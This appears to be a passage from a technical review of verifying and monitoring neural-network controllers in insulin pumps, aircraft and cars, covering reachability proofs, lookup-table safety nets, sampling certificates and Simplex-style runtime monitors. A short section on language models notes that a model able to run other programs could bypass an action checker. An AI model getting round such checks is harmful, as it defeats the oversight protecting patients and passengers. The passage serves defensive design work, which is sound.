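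The usual method is reachability analysis. The tool starts with the set of all permitted initial states and bounds the network's output over that set. It then uses a model of the system to calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in one control period later, and repeats the process from that set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the periods covered. Because the sets can include states the system cannot reach, an overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm.

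Errors in the calculated range of insulin levels can build up quickly. Suppose the pump's wearer has between 1.0 and 1.2 units of insulin on board, I(n), and the network outputs a dose, d(n), of 1.7 units minus that amount, so between 0.5 and 0.7. Under the body model I(n+1) = 0.9 I(n) + d(n), the next amount is 1.7 − 0.1 I(n), which lies between 1.58 and 1.60. A tool that treats the dose and the insulin on board as unrelated intervals gets 1.40 to 1.78 instead. This range is nearly twice as wide as the starting range, although the true range has shrunk to a tenth of its width, and the tool uses the wider range as the starting point for the next step. Good tools therefore record how the dose depends on the state.

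*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls the acceleration of a car following another. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at 30 to 32 metres per second, and the front car begins to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved this for the first 5 seconds of driving, and each proof took at most 3.2 seconds.

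The proof assumes that the sensors are exact, that the front car brakes at exactly this rate and that the equations describe both cars correctly. The front car would need about 16 seconds to stop, but the proof's short horizon ends while both cars are still moving, so the most dangerous moment might come later.

In another of the problems, the result depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten one-second steps. The pilot may accelerate more or less strongly when following the advice. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved the property assuming that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but two tools found a violation with the worst permitted choice. The aircraft are still at least 15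 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near-collision, but an assessor would need to know what the proof assumed about the pilot's response.

Timing assumptions can also reverse a result. Three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into its target range when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the updates as continuous, and under that assumption the pendulum misses the target.

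The controllers in these problems have at most about 1,000 units, but some problems are still too hard for the tools to solve. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft would stay within its speed limit for 40 seconds. Training can also make verification faster. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

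A developer can remove the time horizon by combining a property of the network with an induction argument that shows no step leads out of a set of safe states. The vancomycin and crosswind proofs do this. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this type, Cersyve, whose systems have two to six state variables. Three tools decided all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

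### Which methods and applications researchers have covered

The wider literature has similar limits. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and June 2025 and sorts them into eight groups. Three cover the techniques above: reachability and over-approximation, SMT solving, and integer programming. A fourth uses model checking. Two more, runtime verification and shielding (which blocks unsafe actions), work while the system is in use. The last two are control barrier functions, which define a safe set the system must not leave, and risk verification.

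The review covers only part of the field, because Newcomb searched four digital libraries, required each study to mention formal methods or formal verification explicitly, and excluded work on cybersecurity. The main gaps the review identifies are the limited size of the models the methods can handle, the weak connection between training and verification, and the shortage of tests in real systems. It lists large language models as a subject for future research.

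Medical devices are poorly represented in the competitions. The 12 closed-loop problems are all mechanical, from pendulums to aircraft, and none includes a patient. In VNN-COMP, the closest benchmark to a medical device is the classifier for questions to medical chatbots. A pump developer would have to supply the patient model as well as the property to be proved, and couldn't infer from the published solve rates how long the proof would take.

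## Substitutes for a full proof: exhaustive enumeration and statistical bounds

When a verification tool runs out of time, or a network is too large for any tool, a developer has two other options. If the network has few inputs and each takes a limited number of values, the developer can run it on every combination. This exhaustive enumeration can be as strong as a proof. The developer can also run any network on a random sample of inputs and calculate how often it could fail, but this supports much weaker claims.

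### Running the network on every input

Suppose the invented pump's network reads three values: glucose in whole mg/dl, its change since the last reading, and insulin on board in hundredths of a unit. The useful-dosing requirement is a dose of at least 0.5 units when glucose is above 180 and not falling, and insulin on board is below 2.0 units. If glucose readings go up to 400 and rise by at most 30 per step, this requirement covers 220 glucose values, 31 changes and 200 insulin levels, or 1,364,000 combinations.

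If a network has few enough possible inputs, a computer can check all of them in seconds. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) ran a collision-avoidance network on 860,672 inputs in 0.9 seconds, and the outputs can be used to check any number of properties. A conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check one property of the same network. Enumeration also runs the real code, so it accounts for rounding errors, which many verifiers don't model accurately.

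If the pump's network outputs too low a dose for some input combinations, the developer can list those combinations in a table with a dose of 0.5 units and have the software check the table before using the network. The table and the network together then meet the requirement for every permitted input.

However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A network that read the last twelve glucose values, each a whole number between 40 and 400, would have about 5 × 10³⁰ possible combinations.

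### Safety nets for collision avoidance

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two simplified, open-source versions of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. In both, a lookup table gives the best advice for each point on a grid of possible encounters.

This table is the specification. The system must match it at every grid point, whereas each ACAS Xu property in the previous section covered part of the input space. Any mistake in the table therefore becomes part of the requirement.

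The method has four steps:

1. Train the networks on the whole table. Developers normally hold back some data to see how a network handles new cases, but here there are no new grid points, so memorising the table is the goal.
2. Run the networks at every grid point.
3. Store each point where a network is wrong, with the correct advice, in a smaller table.
4. In flight, round the encounter to the nearest grid point and look for it in the smaller table. Use the network only if the point isn't there.

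Christensen and colleagues call the combination a Safety Net. A poor network increases the size of the smaller table but can't make the advice wrong at a grid point. They tried networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, and those with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units generally worked best. ReLU units performed better than two newer alternatives. Training the networks only to pick the best advice, instead of reproducing the table's score for every option, also helped.

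| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers in the final networks | 3, with 100 units each | 5, with 100 units each |
| Grid points where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

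### How much memory a safety net saves

A table for the real system needs at least 4 GiB, but a recent flight management computer has only 512 MB. Both safety nets would fit in that space. On a workstation, they give advice in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the aircraft needs new advice once a second.

Christensen and colleagues report size reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but they compare their safety nets with the 4 GiB table, which covers many more encounters. HCAS has only about 2.2 million grid points, so a plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the HCAS safety net. For VCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. More compact storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list, but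 the HCAS networks alone are larger than the HCAS list.

The prototypes therefore show that the method gives correct advice, but not yet that it saves memory. It could save memory at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, which would not fit in 512 MB even at one byte each. They expect a safety net for that grid to be considerably larger than their prototypes.

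### Inputs between the grid points

Aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. The original systems interpolate between the table's scores, whereas the new safety nets round to the nearest point. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's assumed position by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 390 feet sideways at a distance of 5,000 feet. At the longest ranges the points are 8,000 feet apart, so rounding can change the distance by up to 4,000 feet.

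Because rounding is part of the system, the check shows that, for every input, the pilot gets the table's advice for the rounded position. Showing that this advice suits the actual position requires separate evidence, and Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which a rounded table gave effective advice. Without the rounding step, the check would provide no evidence about inputs between grid points, because a network can be right at two neighbouring points and wrong between them.

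An earlier safety net covered the space between points directly. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes using boundaries from the table's grid. Verification tools then checked whether all the advice the network could give within each box was consistent with the table's advice for that box. If the tools couldn't confirm this, the box went into the safety net.

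This guarantee holds over continuous regions, but it is less exact. If the table's advice for a box includes both "weak left" and "strong left", the network may give either one anywhere in the box. The guarantee is also harder to obtain, because slower solvers had to handle the boxes that a fast bounding tool could not settle. The study covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. The new method needs no solver and covers all the HCAS and VCAS grid points, although HCAS also fixes both speeds.

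Neither guarantee shows that aircraft will avoid each other. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* examines an earlier system that used networks without a safety net, and finds collisions even with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flies straight. A safety net would prevent collisions caused by a network departing from the table, but not those caused by the table itself or by rounding.

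### When a safety net is enough

Christensen and colleagues match their method to eleven objectives in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper. Their case is strongest for the objective of verifying the model against its requirements, since the sweep tests every grid point against the table. EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. This gap is zero on the grid because the sweep leaves no points untested.

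The case is weaker for robustness in adverse conditions. A sensor error can place an aircraft at the wrong grid point, and the safety net will then give advice suited to that point instead of the aircraft's true position. EASA has separate objectives for the model as installed, so a developer should repeat the sweep on the avionics computer, where small differences in arithmetic could change which advice scores highest. EASA has not endorsed this mapping to its objectives, and the proposed Issue 3 renumbers them.

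An assessor could reasonably accept a safety net in place of a proof if the authority recognises the table as the specification, the sweep covered every grid point on the target hardware, and separate evidence shows that rounding does no harm. The software must also detect inputs outside the grid and hand them to another part of the system.

### A certificate based on sampling

A network that processes camera images has too many possible inputs to enumerate. For such networks, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies, such as pictures with a certain amount of noise. The developer then uses a sampling tool to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the network passes if the bound is within the authority's limit. An assessor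 can repeat the test without access to the network's parameters, and the developer must repeat it after any material update.

The tool is RoMA, which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed to test a network around one input at a time:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly and make, for example, 1,000 randomly altered copies.
2. For each copy, record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong label.
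3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and test again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Use the bell curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would exceed a chosen threshold.

In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of altered copies would fail.

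An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a sample of pictures in one category, averages the results, and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) used 100 pictures in each of ten categories. Airplanes scored highest, at 99.91%, but the error margin was 5 percentage points, so the result supports only a claim that the true figure is above about 95%. The calculation also relied on the bell curve to set the range of possible scores.

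Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians. They take aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. The developer would then alter pictures of pedestrians in these three ways and run gRoMA. The case study describes the procedure but contains no measurements.

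The limit is per hour, but the tool estimates failures per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if a single missed picture could cause a crash, the limit per picture would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. The tool also starts only from pictures that the network classifies correctly, so its estimate leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in the unaltered picture, which may be the most important kind of failure.

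### How accurate the estimates are

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method that keeps dividing the input space until it can classify each region as safe or unsafe. The exact method finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's results were within one percentage point of the exact ones. On five ACAS Xu networks with 300 units each, the exact method timed out after 24 hours, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes.

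Levy and Perl present the agreement as a result for the 300-unit networks, but they had no exact answer for any of those. The six small networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs. An error of one percentage point is minor at those rates, but it is ten million times a limit of 10⁻⁹. RoMA underestimated the failure rate in four of the six cases.

For small networks, other tools can bound the failure rate without assuming a bell curve. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a branch-and-bound tool that splits the inputs into boxes and tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. The developer must know how likely each input is, and such tools can be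 slow. In tests for *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), a branch-and-bound method timed out on every ACAS Xu benchmark, although two other methods produced bounds.

### Why the bell curve fails where it matters most

Suppose the scores for wrong labels have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A failure threshold of 0.6 is then six standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. But the highest of 1,000 scores from a bell curve is usually only a little over three standard deviations above the mean. The sample contains no information about scores beyond that point, so the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes almost entirely from the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve.

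Suppose one altered picture in 10,000 lands in a small region where the network is badly wrong. A sample of 1,000 will miss this region 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The sampled scores can still pass the test for a bell curve, in which case RoMA would report a failure rate 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such a narrow region could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

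Real scores often don't fit the normal curve. Levy and Katz found that fewer than 13% of 10,000 test pictures gave normally distributed scores before rescaling. With rescaling, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. Levy and Perl suggest that when scores fail the normality test, the developer could narrow the range of inputs until they pass. An assessor should be wary of this, because the certificate would then cover only conditions chosen to pass the test, and the vehicle may still meet others.

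RoMA also assumes that disturbances are random, like scratches on a lens. An attacker searches for an input that causes a failure, and can succeed even if such inputs are extremely rare. The certificate is therefore not evidence of security, which Article 15 of the AI Act also requires.

### Counting failures instead

A simpler method, the binomial bound, makes no assumption about the scores. The developer runs the network on independent inputs from the conditions of use and counts the failures. If there are none, about 4.6/p trials are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below p, compared with 3/p for 95% confidence. If there is one failure, 99% confidence requires about 6.6/p trials.

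Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't assume a bell curve when each trial either passes or fails, but it needs far more trials than necessary when failures are rare. Levy and Perl write that developers can use it to calculate the sample size for a limit of 10⁻⁹, but they don't give that size. The table shows the number of failure-free trials each method needs for 99% confidence.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Binomial bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
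|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At 10,000 pictures a second, testing for a failure rate below one in a billion would take about five days with the binomial test and about 7 million years with the Hoeffding test. But the binomial test needs 4.6 billion independent pictures that represent real driving, and altered copies of the same 100 pictures don't count as new scenes. If the network handles all 100 scenes correctly, the developer can claim with 99% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 4.5% of scenes.

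Sampling is suitable evidence when an occasional failure is tolerable, for example because another component catches it. For the pump, 46,000 independent, representative dosing decisions without a failure would support a limit of one unhelpfully low dose in 10,000, while the proof about the limiter covers overdoses. RoMA can still help during development, since it needs few samples and shows where a network is weak. In one of Levy and Katz's experiments, altered pictures of cats were more than four times as likely to fail as altered pictures of trucks. But an assessor shouldn't accept a failure rate that depends on the bell curve holding far beyond the sampled scores.

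## Designing a runtime monitor and its fallback

If a developer cannot prove a network correct or test it for long enough, they can still use it if a runtime monitor detects its failures and a fallback controller takes over. Both the monitor and the fallback have to be simple enough to verify, and the monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work.

### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers developed this design, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s to try out new control software on running systems. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace its spread through aerospace to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". For example, a fast but unverified program can sort a list, a short verified program can check the result, and a slower verified program can sort the list again if the check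 fails. The output is then correct even if the fast program makes a mistake. Controlling a vehicle is harder than sorting because nobody can undo a bad steering command, so the check has to happen before the command causes damage.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, sets requirements for this design, mainly for unmanned aircraft. An unverified "complex function", such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, and a switch passes on the output of either the complex function or the verified fallback, called the "recovery function". Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback need the design assurance level that the complex function's task would otherwise require.

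A person can fill either role. In F-16 fighters, the pilot is the unverified function. An automatic system leaves the pilot in control until a collision with the ground is imminent, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, a rate at which each second of delay means losing at least 900 feet.

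### When the switch has to happen

The arrangement is safe only if the switch happens while the fallback can still recover. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states this condition formally. The system must start in a set of states from which the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the system in that set. If the checker also never approves an unsafe action, every action the system carries out is safe, because it is either an approved proposal or the fallback's own action.

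The checker must also reject any proposal that would take the system out of the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. For example, a steering command can keep an aircraft on the runway for the next tenth of a second but leave it heading for the grass too fast to stop in time.

An invented taxiing aircraft shows how to calculate the switching point. A neural network steers it along the centre line of a runway using camera images. The aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the line, and if the steering goes wrong, it drifts sideways at up to 1.5 m/s. Sensing the problem, deciding to switch and stopping the drift take 2.0 s in total, so the switch must occur at

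8 − 1.5 × 2.0 = 5.0 m.

ASTM distinguishes the trigger threshold, here the 5 m line, from the predefined bound, here the 8 m line. Crossing the threshold activates the fallback, while crossing the bound means that the whole arrangement has failed.

The threshold is highly sensitive to the assumptions. If the position measurement can be wrong by 0.5 m, the threshold moves in to 4.5 m. If the aircraft taxis at half the speed and therefore drifts half as fast, it moves out to 6.5 m. If the fallback is a human pilot and the whole recovery takes 5 s, the threshold is only 0.5 m, and the aircraft would constantly cross it during ordinary steering.

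Sometimes no threshold works. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) gives a limit of 2 m for a real unmanned aircraft. With the invented drift and delay, the aircraft could move 3 m before recovering, so it could exceed the limit even if it started exactly on the line. The designer would have to reduce the speed or the delay.

### False alarms

At ten checks a second, the monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them raise a false alarm and every alarm triggers a switch to the fallback, the aircraft switches unnecessarily 36 times an hour.

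The designer could require three alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which reduces false switches to about 0.00004 an hour. Waiting for two more checks adds 0.2 s, so the threshold moves in to 8 − 1.5 × 2.2 = 4.7 m.

However, successive camera frames are not independent, because a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that 0.1% of checks still raise false alarms, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next check. The alarms then come in about 3.6 bursts an hour, and 81% of the bursts last at least three checks. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false switches only from 3.6 to 2.9 an hour.

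The 4.7 m threshold also assumes that the monitor raises an alarm at every check once the danger is real. If it misses one, the count restarts and the switch happens later. Requiring three alarms in any five checks would tolerate two misses, but it could delay the switch by another 0.4 s, which would lower the threshold to 4.4 m. More false alarms would also trigger the switch.

ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent "chattering", or frequent switching to and from the fallback. If the network regained control as soon as the aircraft came back inside the threshold, a persistent steering fault would soon push it out again. A better rule might require the aircraft to stay within 2 m of the line for ten seconds before the network regains control.

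### What a monitor can check

The position check is only one option. The table compares five kinds of monitor for the taxiing aircraft.

| What the monitor checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | It is daylight and the runway is dry | Misses network errors in permitted conditions |
| Novelty of the input | The camera image resembles the training images | Misses errors on familiar images |
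| Limits on the output | The steering angle is at most 10 degrees | Misses wrong commands within the limit |
| Temporal-logic property | After a halt command, the aircraft stops within 10 seconds | May detect a violation only after the deadline |
| Predicted future state | If the aircraft brakes now, it will stop within 8 m of the line | Depends on the accuracy of the prediction |

A temporal-logic monitor evaluates a formula, for example in signal temporal logic, as the data arrive. The formula needs a deadline if it requires something to happen. No monitor can report a violation of "the aircraft eventually stops", because the aircraft might still stop later.

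A monitor can give earlier warnings if it predicts problems. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that must warn test pilots in time to abort a manoeuvre, even though the aircraft's exact behaviour is not yet known. The developers calibrate its alerts beforehand on simulated flights, so it does not have to run simulations in the air. The calibration becomes less reliable the more real flights differ from the simulated ones.

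Monitoring the inputs of a vision network is more difficult. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three problems, using the example of a network that finds the runway during landing. The aircraft can be outside its ODD. It can be inside the ODD while the image is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Or the image can be outside the model's scope, meaning this particular network gets it wrong. Only the last is necessarily an error. A network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones, so novelty is a rough proxy for error.

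Detecting novel inputs still matters because test results apply only to the kind of data the developer tested. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), treats checking that inputs fit the right distribution as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee on new data.

Novelty detectors can miss a large share of unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested several on a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and gave it six sets of unfamiliar ones. A detector that used the network's confidence missed 51% of the unfamiliar images on average, and their new detector missed 33%. Training with examples of unfamiliar images reduced the misses considerably, but developers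 seldom know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Even with that many misses, the detectors rejected 5% of familiar images. At ten images a second, this would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour. Relaxing the setting until only 0.1% of familiar images raise an alarm would make the detectors miss more unfamiliar images.

Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of missed objects. A detector that overlooks an object may produce no candidate, and therefore no confidence score to check (*TRIM*, 2026). *TRIM* instead monitors activity inside a network that detects objects in laser scans.

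A monitor can also test whether several outputs agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation. The network locates several features of the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each, and the monitor checks whether they are consistent with a single aircraft position. This check could catch one misplaced corner, but it might miss the error if the network mistook a parallel taxiway for the runway, because all the features could still agree.

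### Correcting an output instead of switching

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces it with a permitted one if necessary. The insulin pump's dose limiter is a shield, because it reduces an excessive dose and leaves the network in use.

Control barrier functions extend this idea to continuous motion. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the taxiing aircraft is y metres from the centre line, h can be 8 − y. The controller must then satisfy

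dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant. With α = 0.5 per second, the aircraft may drift outwards at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 5 m from the line, at 0.5 m/s when it is 7 m away, and not at all at 8 m. The filter usually picks the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed.

The condition assumes that commands take effect immediately. With a 2.0 s delay, an aircraft 5 m from the line and drifting at 1.5 m/s would reach the 8 m limit before the first correction had any effect. The function h must therefore allow for the delay. It must also allow for the steering limits, or there may be no available command that satisfies the condition.

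Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with steering limits by simulating the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would stay within every limit and end in a condition that the aircraft can maintain. Here h is the smallest margin along the simulated path. Their system, Guardrails, then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

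command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how early the fallback takes effect. With β = 1, the fallback has 5% of the weight at a margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 0.5, and all of it at the edge.

### Limits for language models

An instruction in a language model's prompt, such as "Never give more than 1 unit", makes a violation less likely but does not rule it out. An enforceable limit has to be in conventional code that checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. In the diabetes controller described earlier, for example, a hard-coded layer reduces the doses that a language model proposes.

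The design by Bansal and colleagues works with any model that proposes actions. If a proposal fails the check, the safety layer returns the violated constraints and requests another proposal. If that also fails, the layer uses the fallback. This should suit language models, which can take the constraints as text, provided that the calculation of the switching point includes the time for a second attempt.

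The checking code should accept only commands from a fixed list, with numbers in stated units, and reject anything it cannot interpret. It should get the current state from sensors and its own records, not from the model's description. It must also be the only route to the pump or motor, because a model that can run other programs might otherwise bypass it.

Checking actions one at a time may not be enough, since ten permitted doses can add up to an overdose. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar point about high-level driving commands. Its filter checks whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

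This kind of code cannot control free text. If a model outputs an instruction for a patient to inject ten units by hand, the dose limiter receives no command to block.

### Tests on aircraft

Collins Aerospace and its partners developed an early demonstration with a neural network on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a network that estimated the position of the centre line from camera images. Three monitors also estimated the aircraft's distance from the line, one from GPS velocity, one from conventional image processing and one from measured acceleration.

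A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commanded normal speed, slow or halt. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Slowing down avoided unnecessary stops on the runway because it shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve. Another monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, so the aircraft could resume after a temporary problem.

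To provoke failures, the team tested one network at 4 p.m. after training it only on morning images, and another at noon after training it only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Deliberately bad networks are a good way to test a monitor, but a few demonstrations cannot show how often it would miss a subtler fault.

Guardrails (Singletary and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from flight tests of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 tests, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and never left its permitted airspace.

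Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in several tests. Guardrails limited only the g-force it commanded, and the aircraft overshot the command because its real actuators are more complicated than the modeled ones. Under ASTM's definition, exceeding a predefined bound by any amount is a failure. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the commanded limit or using a better actuator model.

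The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A more aggressive fallback would reduce this but leave the pilot with less control. The filter withstood deliberate misuse by a pilot, but because a human flew all the tests, they don't show how it would handle a neural network's errors.

### How monitors and fallbacks fail

A monitor that shares a sensor with the network can fail when the network does. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an error gets through once in 10 million hours. If a tenth of the network's errors come from glare that also blinds the monitor, one gets through about once in 100,000 hours, 100 times as often.

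Monitors can share a source of error indirectly. In the Deep Taxi design, the image-processing monitor supplied positions to reset the GPS monitor, and either could provide the starting point for the inertial monitor, so a camera error could spread to all three. Bansal and colleagues show that a safety layer can sometimes use a network's output without losing its guarantee. For example, it can use lane boundaries from a network that is independent of the obstacle detector. But they count two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even when both read the same sensors, so an assessor should also ask how a dirty or dazzled sensor would affect both.

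The fallback can be dangerous too, as when a pump stops delivering insulin for too long. Bansal and colleagues note that the fallback in an earlier driving system, Perception Simplex, could only stop the car completely. That is sensible in front of an obstacle but dangerous on a level crossing or in fast traffic. The developer has to verify the fallback from the states in which the monitor will activate it, including high speeds and unusual angles. The developer also has to check regularly that the fallback still works, because a fault in a rarely used controller can go unnoticed for months.

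Operators who see 36 false switches an hour will look for a way to disable the monitor, and developers may weaken it themselves. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the developers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to suppress emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that time.

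### What a runtime assurance plan must contain

ASTM has designers write the requirements for the monitor and fallback into the specification of the larger system and then verify them. Together with the failures above, those requirements suggest that a plan must contain:

- **Bounds and thresholds.** The limits that keep the system safe, the point at which the monitor acts, and the calculation that connects them, including the assumed drift and measurement errors.
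- **Coverage.** The conditions in which both the monitor and the fallback work. If the monitor works in all weather but the developer has verified the brakes only on dry runways, the arrangement covers only dry runways. The plan must also explain how the system stays within these conditions.
- **Inputs.** The data that each component uses, the checks on those data, and every sensor or estimate that the monitor shares with the network.
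- **Timing.** The longest time from sensor reading to completed recovery, measured on the real hardware.
- **Error rates.** The acceptable rates of false alarms and missed failures, with test results that reflect the correlation between successive readings.
- **Switching rules.** How many alarms trigger the fallback, which fallback has priority if there are several, when the network may regain control, and how the design prevents chattering and sudden jolts.
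- **Evidence for the verified parts.** The assurance level of the monitor, switch and fallback, and the proofs and tests that support it.
- **Component failures.** How the system detects a failed monitor, switch or fallback, and what it does next.
- **Human control.** Who may disable the monitor, for how long, and how the system records it. If a person is the fallback, the plan also needs measured reaction times.

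## Reviewing the evidence: assumptions, tools and the assurance case

An assessor who receives a proof has to decide how much it shows about the product. The developer may have proved the wrong property or assumed something false. The proof may describe a model that differs from the shipped software, the tool may have given a wrong result, or others may be unable to repeat the result. Aviation has detailed rules for reviewing formal evidence, and assessors in other industries can borrow them.

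### What DO-333 requires of a proof

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as the standard for conventional airborne software. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets a developer replace some tests with proofs. Joyce (2011) explained in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the supplement applies only where formal results replace testing. A developer who runs a model checker just to find bugs doesn't need it.

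*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the rules and how two aircraft makers worked with them. A formal method consists of a model with an exact mathematical meaning and an analysis of that model. The analysis must be sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but must never report that a property holds when it doesn't. The developer must also understand and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can report.

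Testers normally measure structural coverage, which shows the parts of the code that their tests have run. A part that no test reached can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 substitutes four other checks:

- Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption has a justification.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
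- Outputs depend only on the inputs that the design intends.
- A reviewer has looked for code that no requirement explains, including code that can never run.

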